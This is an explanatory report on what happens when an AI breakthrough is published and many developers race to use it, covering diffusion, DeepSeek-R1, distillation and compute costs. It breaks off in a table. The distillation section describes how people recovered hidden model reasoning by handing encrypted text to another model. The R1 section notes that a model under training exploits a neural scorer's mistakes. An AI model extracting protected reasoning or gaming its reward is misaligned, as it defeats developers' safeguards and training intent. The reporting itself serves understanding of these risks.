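# What happens when an AI breakthrough is published and many developers race to use it

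## What is the scenario, and who takes it seriously?

An algorithmic breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new method that gives far more capability from the same computing power, or the same capability from far less. Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Usually a better method helps its inventors for a while, then spreads to other developers and speeds up the field a little. In this scenario, a much bigger breakthrough opens the way to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and everyone gets the method at about the same time.

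Suppose that a university group finds such a method. Its experiments are small and cheap, but its systems learn things that the largest commercial models have failed to learn. The group puts a paper online and, some weeks later, the code. The big AI companies and several governments assign teams to it the same day. Start-ups and hobbyists who could never have paid for a leading model under the old methods start work on it too. They all know that the others have read the paper, so anyone who pauses to make the new systems safe must expect that someone else won't. Nothing like this has happened on this scale, so claims about the later stages rest on argument and modelling, with some evidence from smaller cases.

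How bad the outcome could be depends on what kind of AI the method leads to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, including running long projects alone. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best people in essentially every field, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an AI Futures Project story about rival companies, events depend more on the speed of takeoff than on the year AGI arrives.

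*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment in its glossary as the work of making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. But an obedient AI can also do harm if its owner wants something terrible, or if thousands of owners want things that are harmful in combination. People worry most about disempowerment, the lasting loss of their ability to steer what happens to them, whether it happens in a week or gradually over decades.

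In a unipolar world one actor controls advanced AI, and in a multipolar world many independent actors do. The blog essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that most discussion until recently assumed a unipolar outcome. That outcome starts with a lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. If the lead is valuable enough, it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to overcome all the others together. Publishing a breakthrough seems to make a unipolar outcome less likely, because the inventors give away the lead they would have had.

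### Four levels of disclosure

When a method becomes public, other developers may learn only that it works, or they may get a paper, working code or the trained model itself. Rethink Priorities' 2022 report *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines how such knowledge spread for GPT-3, which OpenAI made public in May 2020, and eight similar language models. It gives numerical estimates, though they are one researcher's and have wide ranges.

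Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitation more than anything else, including donated compute and free software tools. DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the engineers, data and machines to build a similar model. On Rethink Priorities' reading, they were held back because they had not grasped how useful such a model would be, or how predictably these models improve as they grow. So a laboratory that announces a spectacular result but keeps its method secret still shows its richest rivals what is worth building.

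A paper adds the design of the system, the training procedure, and usually the hyperparameters, which are the settings developers fix before training starts. A companion post, *Publication decisions for large language models*, estimates that published hyperparameters save about 8% of the compute cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, used GPT-3's settings because it could not afford its own search for good ones, and this perhaps saved it two weeks. These gains are modest, but they come from a case in which most of the ideas were already public and compute was the main obstacle. When the main obstacle is not knowing the idea, a good paper could provide most of what a follower lacks.

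Working code saves a follower the time it takes to implement a method without errors, and its value depends on who the follower is. By the same post's estimate, if OpenAI had released GPT-3's training code beforehand, EleutherAI would have finished its own model about two months sooner, while Meta, with far more experienced staff, would have finished its replica about two weeks sooner. Top developers had private code that did the same job. According to the post, public code would still have been significant if it contained major efficiency improvements that were new even to a top developer. The case studies contained no strong example of that, but an algorithmic breakthrough would be one.

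A developer can also release a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, which is called open-weight. Rethink Priorities estimated that by late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run a GPT-3-like model on their own equipment, although only well-funded companies and their partners had managed to build one. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it on a small set of examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward.

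A developer who has only a model's weights cannot repeat its training, which also requires the data and the training code. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need substantial compute and skill even to run. Their framework, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, omits loss of control from its list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI has an interest in this conclusion because it releases models openly itself. The judgement also concerns only finished models, whereas each reader of a published method can use it to build a new system with whatever aims and safeguards they choose, or with no safeguards.

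An ability can also spread through distillation, which doesn't require the developer to publish anything. If a developer sells access to a model but keeps its weights private, a rival can still collect the model's answers and train a new model on them, copying much of the ability.

Disclosure helps defenders too. Whether it helps them more than attackers is a question of the offence–defence balance, meaning whether attacking or protecting is easier and cheaper with a given technology. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the answer depends partly on whether adequate defensive measures are possible and whether outsiders would have discovered the knowledge anyway. In computer security, publishing a software flaw often favours defence. AI researchers had applied that conclusion to their own field, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that it may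 not hold there.

### Bergal's vulnerable world

Bergal (2020) stated the scenario early and very directly in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short post for the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. She describes futures in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI, and gives four conditions that would make this particularly likely.

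Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. If the two were equally hard, caution would put a developer at little disadvantage, and the number of developers would matter much less.

Her second condition is that software limits AI progress more than compute does. The right method is then scarcer than compute, and many who learn it already have the compute to use it.

In the next case, private individuals soon get far more compute, and known methods lead more directly to unsafe AGI than to safe AGI. Hardware does limit people at first, but it stops doing so before the safety work is done.

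Finally, organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, so nobody gets a considerable lead. Their information security may be poor, or others may go to extremes, such as extortion, to get the information from researchers. An inventor who publishes the method voluntarily also meets this condition.

Bergal based her view on the field as she saw it in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams were close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could keep a secret from a determined and well-funded opponent. Openness was also the norm among researchers, and a laboratory that gave it up risked losing recruits. That norm was already weakening at the leading companies two years later, when *Publication decisions for large language models* estimated a 70% chance that the top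 three developers would become more closed. The same post described a push for openness from groups that objected to this trend.

She adds a variant in which safe AGI comes first but fails to protect anyone, because it is not good enough at defence to stop the harm from unsafe AGI that others build soon afterwards. This version is more uncomfortable because solving the technical problem of safety is no longer enough. The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* similarly asks people who want one country to race ahead what good it is to reach AGI first and then stand by while rivals catch up.

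Bergal was not sure that this was a distinct or neglected class of scenarios, and she asked readers whether to take it seriously.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied in the comments under Bergal's post that the scenario was unlikely. He argued that a couple of people would be able to build AGI before many could, and that one of them probably would. Once a single AGI was running, he thought, things would very quickly get a lot worse or a lot better, and in either case the world would never reach the point where many people could build one.

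Kokotajlo still thought the scenario likely enough to consider, and he described two situations in which his own argument might not hold. In the first, a huge stock of hardware already exists when a method that can exploit it is discovered, and the technique is poorly kept secret. The number of developers able to build AGI could then jump from none to many almost immediately. In the second, a policy banning or restricting AGI research succeeds for some time. Compute and knowledge would presumably keep accumulating during that time, so many developers could build AGI at once when the policy failed. Kokotajlo also granted that Bergal's variant was plausible, although it more or less contradicts his claim that the first AGI quickly changes everything.

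His argument assumes that the early builders would go ahead, which another commenter questioned. Laws or a widely shared fear of the consequences might leave each actor able to build a misaligned AGI with only a 1% chance of doing so. If five such actors decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 5%. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. On those numbers, the world could well avoid disaster while few actors can build such an AGI, then suffer one when many can. But the 1% is a guess, and may be too low. A sceptical reader had talked to two people who considered building AGI an important personal goal, and one of them claimed to be "prepared to walk over bodies" for it. The reader admitted that two people are too few to generalise from.

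In another reply, a commenter disputed the idea that the first AGI would have so much influence. The commenter imagined one AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each tier costs the same in total, and the commenter argued that the many weaker systems would together outweigh the best one. The commenter conceded that this can break down if deployment is very cheap, because the best system will then exist in many copies and it will matter a lot who uses them. An algorithmic breakthrough might make deployment that cheap, so the argument is weakest in the scenario this report considers.

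### Byrnes's version, and the usual picture

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a more specific version of this scenario. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the human brain does, believes that today's language models will never reach superintelligence but that a different kind of learning algorithm will. He cites the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists, because a single design, compact enough for the genome to specify, was able to invent farming and rockets. The researchers looking for this algorithm work with toy models too small for practical use, and they publish their papers and code openly. Byrnes expects the finished algorithm to need remarkably little compute, so he thinks that tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Even so, his central forecast is that takeoff will be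 so abrupt that some AI gets a decisive strategic advantage.

Most people in the field instead picture a handful of giant firms with giant data centres. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo later helped to write, follows a fictional company whose new facilities can train a model with 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times as much as GPT-4 took, while its competitors invest heavily in their own data centres. Real developers are also betting that compute will remain important. They have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

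The two pictures may also describe successive stages. A commenter under Byrnes's essay expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics chip, someone with a much bigger cluster will use an early form of the same method to automate large parts of AI research. This is close to Kokotajlo's objection, and it has some force, because new methods tend to be inefficient at first and the owners of big clusters have computing power to spare.

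According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and critic of fears about AI, also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry but finds this reassuring. He reasons that no single actor could then keep a lasting decisive advantage, and that countermeasures would appear as they have with earlier technologies. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that people might survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely, so the number of owners has to stay small.

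### What has to be true

The scenario depends on four assumptions, and it fails or changes shape if any of them is wrong.

The scenario requires a large breakthrough. Sudden, broad improvements in AI algorithms are rare, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but the evidence is too limited to rule them out. Even a fundamental new idea might not improve AI systems immediately, because engineers have to adapt it to existing hardware and some innovations show their full effect only in large training runs. Those innovations would favour the owners of large computing clusters.

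The breakthrough also has to be cheap to use. If the method still needs a giant data centre, it only helps a few large companies catch up with the leader, and most developers can't join the race. This assumption is related to the size of the breakthrough, because a big enough gain in efficiency lowers the cost. But a method can just as well make the best systems much better while leaving them as expensive as before.

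The breakthrough then has to spread before anyone can turn a head start into a permanent lead. The GPT-3 record gives some support for this, since the main bottlenecks for the developers who followed were compute and skilled people, not ideas or data. It is much less clear whether the same would hold if the inventors and their government understood the method's value.

The scenario also requires that making the system safe be harder than making it capable, at least for a time. If the paper that explains how to build the system also explains how to build it safely, developers learn both at once, and the remaining worry is deliberate misuse. Byrnes expects a large gap between capability and safety, because he thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take only a little more work, while alignment needs difficult conceptual research that people would have to do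 well in advance. LeCun expects gradual development to close any such gap. Nobody can test either view directly, since the method does not exist yet.

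## How fast does a published AI method spread?

The clearest recent case is the reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, but it kept the rest of the method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals knew that the idea worked and roughly what kind of method it used, but had to work out the rest themselves. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores, along with a paper and the weights, so the case also shows what happens once a method is public.

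### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The first rivals to o1-preview appeared about ten weeks after its release. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview later that month. DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the AI benchmark WeirdML, puts the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months.

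DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a simple way to reward a model during training. The team gave its existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, questions whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics and programming tasks. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. They didn't grade the reasoning itself, and for the first version, R1-Zero, they didn't show the model examples of good reasoning either.

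The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training method compared them with one another. If r is the reward for one answer, that answer's score is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. An older method needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer was. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary.

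During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and correct its own work, although the team had given it no examples of this.

DeepSeek's team also learned what to avoid, which can take a follower as long as learning what works. When a neural network scores the answers, the model being trained tends to exploit the network's mistakes, so the team used fixed rules to score mathematics and code. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team built R1 with thousands of readable examples, two rounds of reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further training examples.

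All this took 147,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero used 512 chips for a little over eight days. The total excludes the base model, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and salaries, so it covers only adding reasoning to a strong model that DeepSeek already had. Other developers with an equally good model could easily have paid this much, but they lacked the method.

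DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, using OpenAI's published scores. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1. The two were also close on competitive programming, but o1 was well ahead on a test of factual knowledge, with 47.0% against 30.1%.

Much of the research DeepSeek built on was already public, and a good deal of it came from American laboratories. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better on hard problems when they write out their steps. OpenAI had published the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek simplified, and DeepSeek had published its simpler version months before o1 appeared. DeepSeek was unusually well prepared, so its 4.3 months may be a poor guide to how long a less experienced developer would have needed.

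The base model had also learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models. DeepSeek denies adding such material on purpose in the final phase of that training. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024, and when R1 appeared, White House adviser David Sacks claimed "substantial evidence" of distillation. If he was right, DeepSeek had more help than its paper describes, and its four months aren't a measure of how long independent rediscovery takes.

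### What publication added

DeepSeek's release removed most of the guesswork for other developers. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reported that they had reproduced the core effect for about $30, in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. These efforts showed that students could experiment with a method that had been a trade secret the previous autumn, though they did not produce a rival to o1.

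DeepSeek also showed a cheaper way to train reasoning models. It used its 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own reasoning models, to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, without applying reinforcement learning to them. It released these models too. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary laptop.

Reasoning spread faster than the previous big advance. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark, while R1 came four months after o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up. This is most likely because matching GPT-4 required a huge new training run, whereas reasoning could be added with little compute to models that several companies already had. Another algorithmic breakthrough would probably spread as fast as reasoning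 did if it could also be added to existing models, but it might take longer if developers had to start from scratch, even with the method published.

### The channels of spread

A follower can get a whole system at once if the developer releases it, as DeepSeek did, or if someone leaks or steals it. Papers and blog posts describe the method. Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed. Conversations at conferences and parties reveal less, often only that something works. Distillation lets a follower copy a system's ability without learning the method. Compute also gets cheaper each year, which lets more people use what they already know.

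The importance of each channel depends on what the follower lacks. Skilled engineers outside the leading companies often have a fair idea of what the next advance might involve. To make AI systems better at long projects, for example, they could try better memory, longer training tasks, or ways for a model to divide and delegate work. They can't test every combination, so even a rumour about which one worked saves them a lot of work. A released model or a distilled copy probably helps these engineers more than another paper does in ordinary times, but a paper describing a real breakthrough would help them more. Strict secrecy could slow several of these channels, but it would do little about cheaper compute or engineers who reach the same idea themselves.

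### Distillation on a large scale

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, issued a joint advisory on the practice. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory accused six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since 2024.

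In the R1 paper, 800,000 examples were enough for DeepSeek to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are about twenty times as many, but the comparison is rough because many of the exchanges may have been short or useless for training, and they would not normally have included the model's full reasoning.

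Rivals want that hidden reasoning most. OpenAI's system sends it in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that tried to recover it. Some moved the encrypted text into a new conversation and asked a model there to decipher it. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign, but did not disclose how many attempts succeeded. Independent researchers had succeeded with a similar attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that month. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The attack stopped working after they reported it.

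OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports that newer protections cut the success rate of one adversarial distillation attack from 54.0% to 0.2% in the company's own tests. OpenAI also trained copies of one model on different material to see what distillation can transfer. Copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than copies trained on summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Asianet Newsable also reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

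Most of these figures come from companies that compete with the developers they accuse and want governments to help them. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its model Kimi K3 by distillation. The distillation attempts were clearly large, but no published number shows how much of any Chinese model's ability came from them.

Distillation would also help spread a published breakthrough, but somewhat later than the paper. Once a developer who had made the method work began selling its system, developers who had failed could distil that system.

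### When a rumour starts a race

In September 2026, a rumour prompted OpenAI to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of them, and set groups of AI agents to work. One of the problems asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. When a related problem was solved, OpenAI moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had produced a proof that the equations can break down. A customer would pay around $15 million for such a run, according to a New Scientist estimate in The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained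 the motive in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026): "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic was wrong. They had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. A colleague of Buckmaster's had heard the rumour from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else. OpenAI learned what the pair had actually proved only after it had finished, when it offered them a joint announcement.

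OpenAI says it was also motivated by a new internal model that had just become much better at mathematics, so the rumour may have affected only the timing. Buckmaster alleges in Scientific American that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and that, on learning of his work, it turned to versions in which an outside force acts on the fluid, which others often ignored. If he is right, news of his work also influenced which versions OpenAI pursued. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and it had put separate groups of agents on versions with and without the force.

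The two teams made their announcements 12 hours apart. They had the rumour in common, and Quanta Magazine reports that both also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already developed.

The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* describes a smaller case, with no reported rumour, in which Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and two professors in California solved the same open problem about encryption. The two teams used the same AI model but different approaches, and submitted their papers three hours apart. In October, according to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

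These are all mathematical results, not methods for building AI. They show that a company with a strong model and spare computing power can change direction within a day, and that people with the same tools and published ideas sometimes reach the same result at almost the same time. But a computer can check a formal proof in hours, while an AI method may need months of training runs before anyone knows whether it works at scale. News coverage also favors near-simultaneous results over the many problems that only one team solved. AI research will become more like these cases if AI systems do more of it, because rival companies could then put similar systems to work on the same question as soon as they heard that it had an answer.

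### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can't easily measure how long a method takes to spread, so they measure how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This lag also depends on money, chips and data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The difference in ability was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of about three to six months in its April 2026 report on its V4 model, as Lawfare notes.

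Estimates of the lag tend to be higher for particular skills. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, for cybersecurity tasks only. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports more recent lags of six to seven months on cybersecurity in October and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

*How far behind are open models* suggests that some of the shorter estimates understate how far open-weight models lag. It compares when closed and open-weight models first passed a given score on each of 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, where developers can see the questions, and eight to ten months on private ones. The authors suspect that open-weight developers let test questions into their training data or train their models towards the tests, and they think the gap in real work is probably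 even larger. The method has weaknesses. Outside companies often run the open-weight models in private tests, and faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Some older scores come from the developers themselves, and an AI model made many of the judgements about which data to include.

Benchmark scores can overstate how far a follower has caught up. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in mathematics, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used it for economically valuable work. DeepSeek acknowledged little progress on software engineering, where it had done little reinforcement learning because the tests take so long to run. But Cloutier and colleagues think the open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

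All these comparisons also leave out the leading developers' unreleased models. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had begun to release that week. Its lead over the open-weight developers was therefore longer than any public benchmark could show.

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders for two years but have not passed them. According to the WeirdML team, the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. This fits the idea that copying is easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and roughly what success looks like, while the leader also spends resources on attempts that fail. But the same pattern would appear if the leaders had more compute, so the trend alone doesn't confirm this explanation. Either way, a published breakthrough would give everyone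 the method at the same time, but it wouldn't make them equally good at finding the next one.

A commenter on the WeirdML team's analysis points out that a follower's model can be good enough for some jobs even when better ones exist. He uses a small open-weight model for some programming work although he has access to a leading closed one. Likewise, a system capable of doing great harm is still dangerous even if a better one has existed for eight months.

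## Would developers still need enormous computing power?

Anyone can read about a published method, but only people with enough compute can use it, so the number of competitors depends on how much compute the method needs.

Suppose training an AI with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP with existing methods, about five times what GPT-4 took. A consumer graphics card, the kind used for video games, can do about 4×10^13 useful operations a second, or roughly 10^20 in a month. Training the AI in a month would then take a million cards. At $2,000 each, the cards would cost $2 billion before buildings and electricity, which only the largest technology companies and the richer governments are likely to pay.

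If a breakthrough cut the compute needed tenfold, a developer would still need 100,000 cards, costing $200 million. Well-funded start-ups, many big companies outside AI and most states could afford that. With a thousandfold cut, a developer would need 1,000 cards, costing $2 million, which universities, medium-sized firms, wealthy individuals and some criminal groups could also afford. With a millionfold cut, one card would be enough. Anyone with a good gaming computer could then try, and skill would be the main limit.

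Actual requirements would differ from these figures. A group willing to train for ten months needs a tenth as many cards, and renting can cost less than buying. But a million gaming cards would spend much of their time passing data to one another, so a large developer would use fewer, stronger chips built for data centres. Developers also use compute for experiments and failed runs. And a cheap method can depend on an expensive starting point. DeepSeek added reasoning to its base model for $294,000, but training that base model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. At the same rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million.

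### More developers and stronger leaders

Cheaper training brings in new developers, but it also helps the ones already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They took the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker and colleagues applied it to methods that need less data.

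Let p be a model's performance and i the money its developer spends on training compute. Then

p = f(i)

where f depends on the price of hardware and the quality of the algorithms. A better method raises the whole curve. At a fixed p, developers need less money than before, so more of them can reach that level (the access effect). At a fixed i, every developer gets a better model for the same money, including the richest (the performance effect).

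In the example, a thousandfold saving lets the owner of 1,000 cards train the dangerous AI. It also lets the owner of a million cards train a model that would previously have taken 10^29 FLOP, if the saving holds at that scale. How much this would help the richest developer dominate the others depends on how the race goes.

Pilz and colleagues divide developers into large investors who push the frontier forward, secondary actors with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups with very little compute. When efficiency improves gradually, a new capability reaches them in that order. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The delay between groups is useful because the first developers to see a dangerous capability can warn others, and governments can prepare before it spreads. A sudden thousandfold saving in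 compute would remove much of the delay between the large investors and the secondary actors.

Their basic model assumes that everyone has equal access to better algorithms. They then drop this assumption as unrealistic, because leading companies increasingly keep their advances to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design in 2023. A published breakthrough would make the assumption true again, at least for that method. It would not equalise spending, which the leaders have raised much faster than everyone else.

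The leaders' advantage also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets improved them very little after that. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, smaller developers could reach it while the leaders gain almost nothing from their extra compute.

### Byrnes's case for a single graphics card

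In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues for something close to the millionfold saving. His argument from the brain rests mainly on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities, so he thinks the algorithm hasn't been discovered yet.

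Byrnes argues that people could have overlooked something so profitable until now, though he grants that such late discoveries are rare. He notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that some mathematical proofs are elegant in hindsight but very hard to find.

He argues that different learning algorithms turn compute into ability at different rates, so the compute used to train language models is weak evidence of how much this other kind of AI would need. Based on his view of what the brain computes, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and could even train it from scratch. He defends this guess in another post.

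Byrnes also says that the new kind of AI would need a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Based on GPT-4, that is 2×10^22 FLOP, which would take the single card in the example almost 17 years, so the card is only a rough indication. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips, and to finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks. That would cost more than using a single card, but the conclusion still holds because thousands of organisations can rent ten H100s.

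Byrnes guesses that once the new approach stops looking irrelevant, 0 to 30 person-years of research would be enough to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years. He thinks language models get nearly all their ability by imitating human text, which made them useful early but gives them little help in going beyond what people know. An AI that learns like a brain would have to start from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes very little more. He thinks any obstacle serious enough to keep the new AI from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing anything impressive.

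He allows at most two years for this last stretch, and a single training run might cover all of it. In 2025 he wrote that the discovery itself was probably 5 to 25 years away.

His estimates of compute and research effort depend on each other less than the essay's story suggests. If the method needs only a few chips but takes ten years to perfect, many developers would still use it, though people would have much more warning. If it needs little further research but a giant data centre, the change would be sudden but involve few developers.

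### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed comment on the essay. He expects the owners of big clusters to benefit first. He thinks the first useful version of the new method might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain does to match top human experts. Closing that gap would take time, and until then developers would depend on how much compute they could get.

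Greenblatt doubts that developers could perfect a simple idea quickly. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's systems. He also expects developers to combine an early version of the new method with language models, or to train it on human examples, because this would give them something useful sooner. Progress would then look more gradual.

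Even Byrnes's comparison with board games partly supports Greenblatt. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from beating ordinary players to beating champions. Greenblatt estimates from the records of DeepMind's Go programs that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If that carried over to general intelligence, a developer who could train an AI with skilled human ability on one card would need 30 to 300 cards to train a superintelligence, which a small company could still buy but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

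He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less compute than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He says this estimate isn't very stable, and that he would raise it a little out of respect for people who disagree with him.

Greenblatt takes a sudden large advance more seriously, meaning a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute (real compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency). He puts the chance of such a jump at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. If the whole 400-fold gain came from a better method, the developer in the example would need 2,500 cards instead of a million, at a cost of $5 million. Even then, the race would be open to thousands of firms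 but not to everyone with a gaming computer.

Byrnes answered that early versions may well work badly, but that this stage could come only a few person-years of research before the end. He also doubts that imitation would help. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means, and a device in her head that made her repeat his words would probably hinder her learning. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another's examples, and that an AI could do this better because it can study far more examples.

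Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so a partial copy of the brain's method ought to be partly useful too. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good answer because it explains how success could be sudden even if the brain evolved gradually. But it applies only if researchers are copying the brain, and they might find a different powerful method whose early versions do work.

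### How quickly training gets cheaper anyway

The compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls every year, even without a dramatic breakthrough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Anson Ho wrote in early 2026, collects estimates of how fast it falls. Two of the main estimates come from studies Ho led. Some of the highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The last column of the table is calculated from each central estimate, assuming a constant rate.

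| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range | Time to a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 6.3 years |
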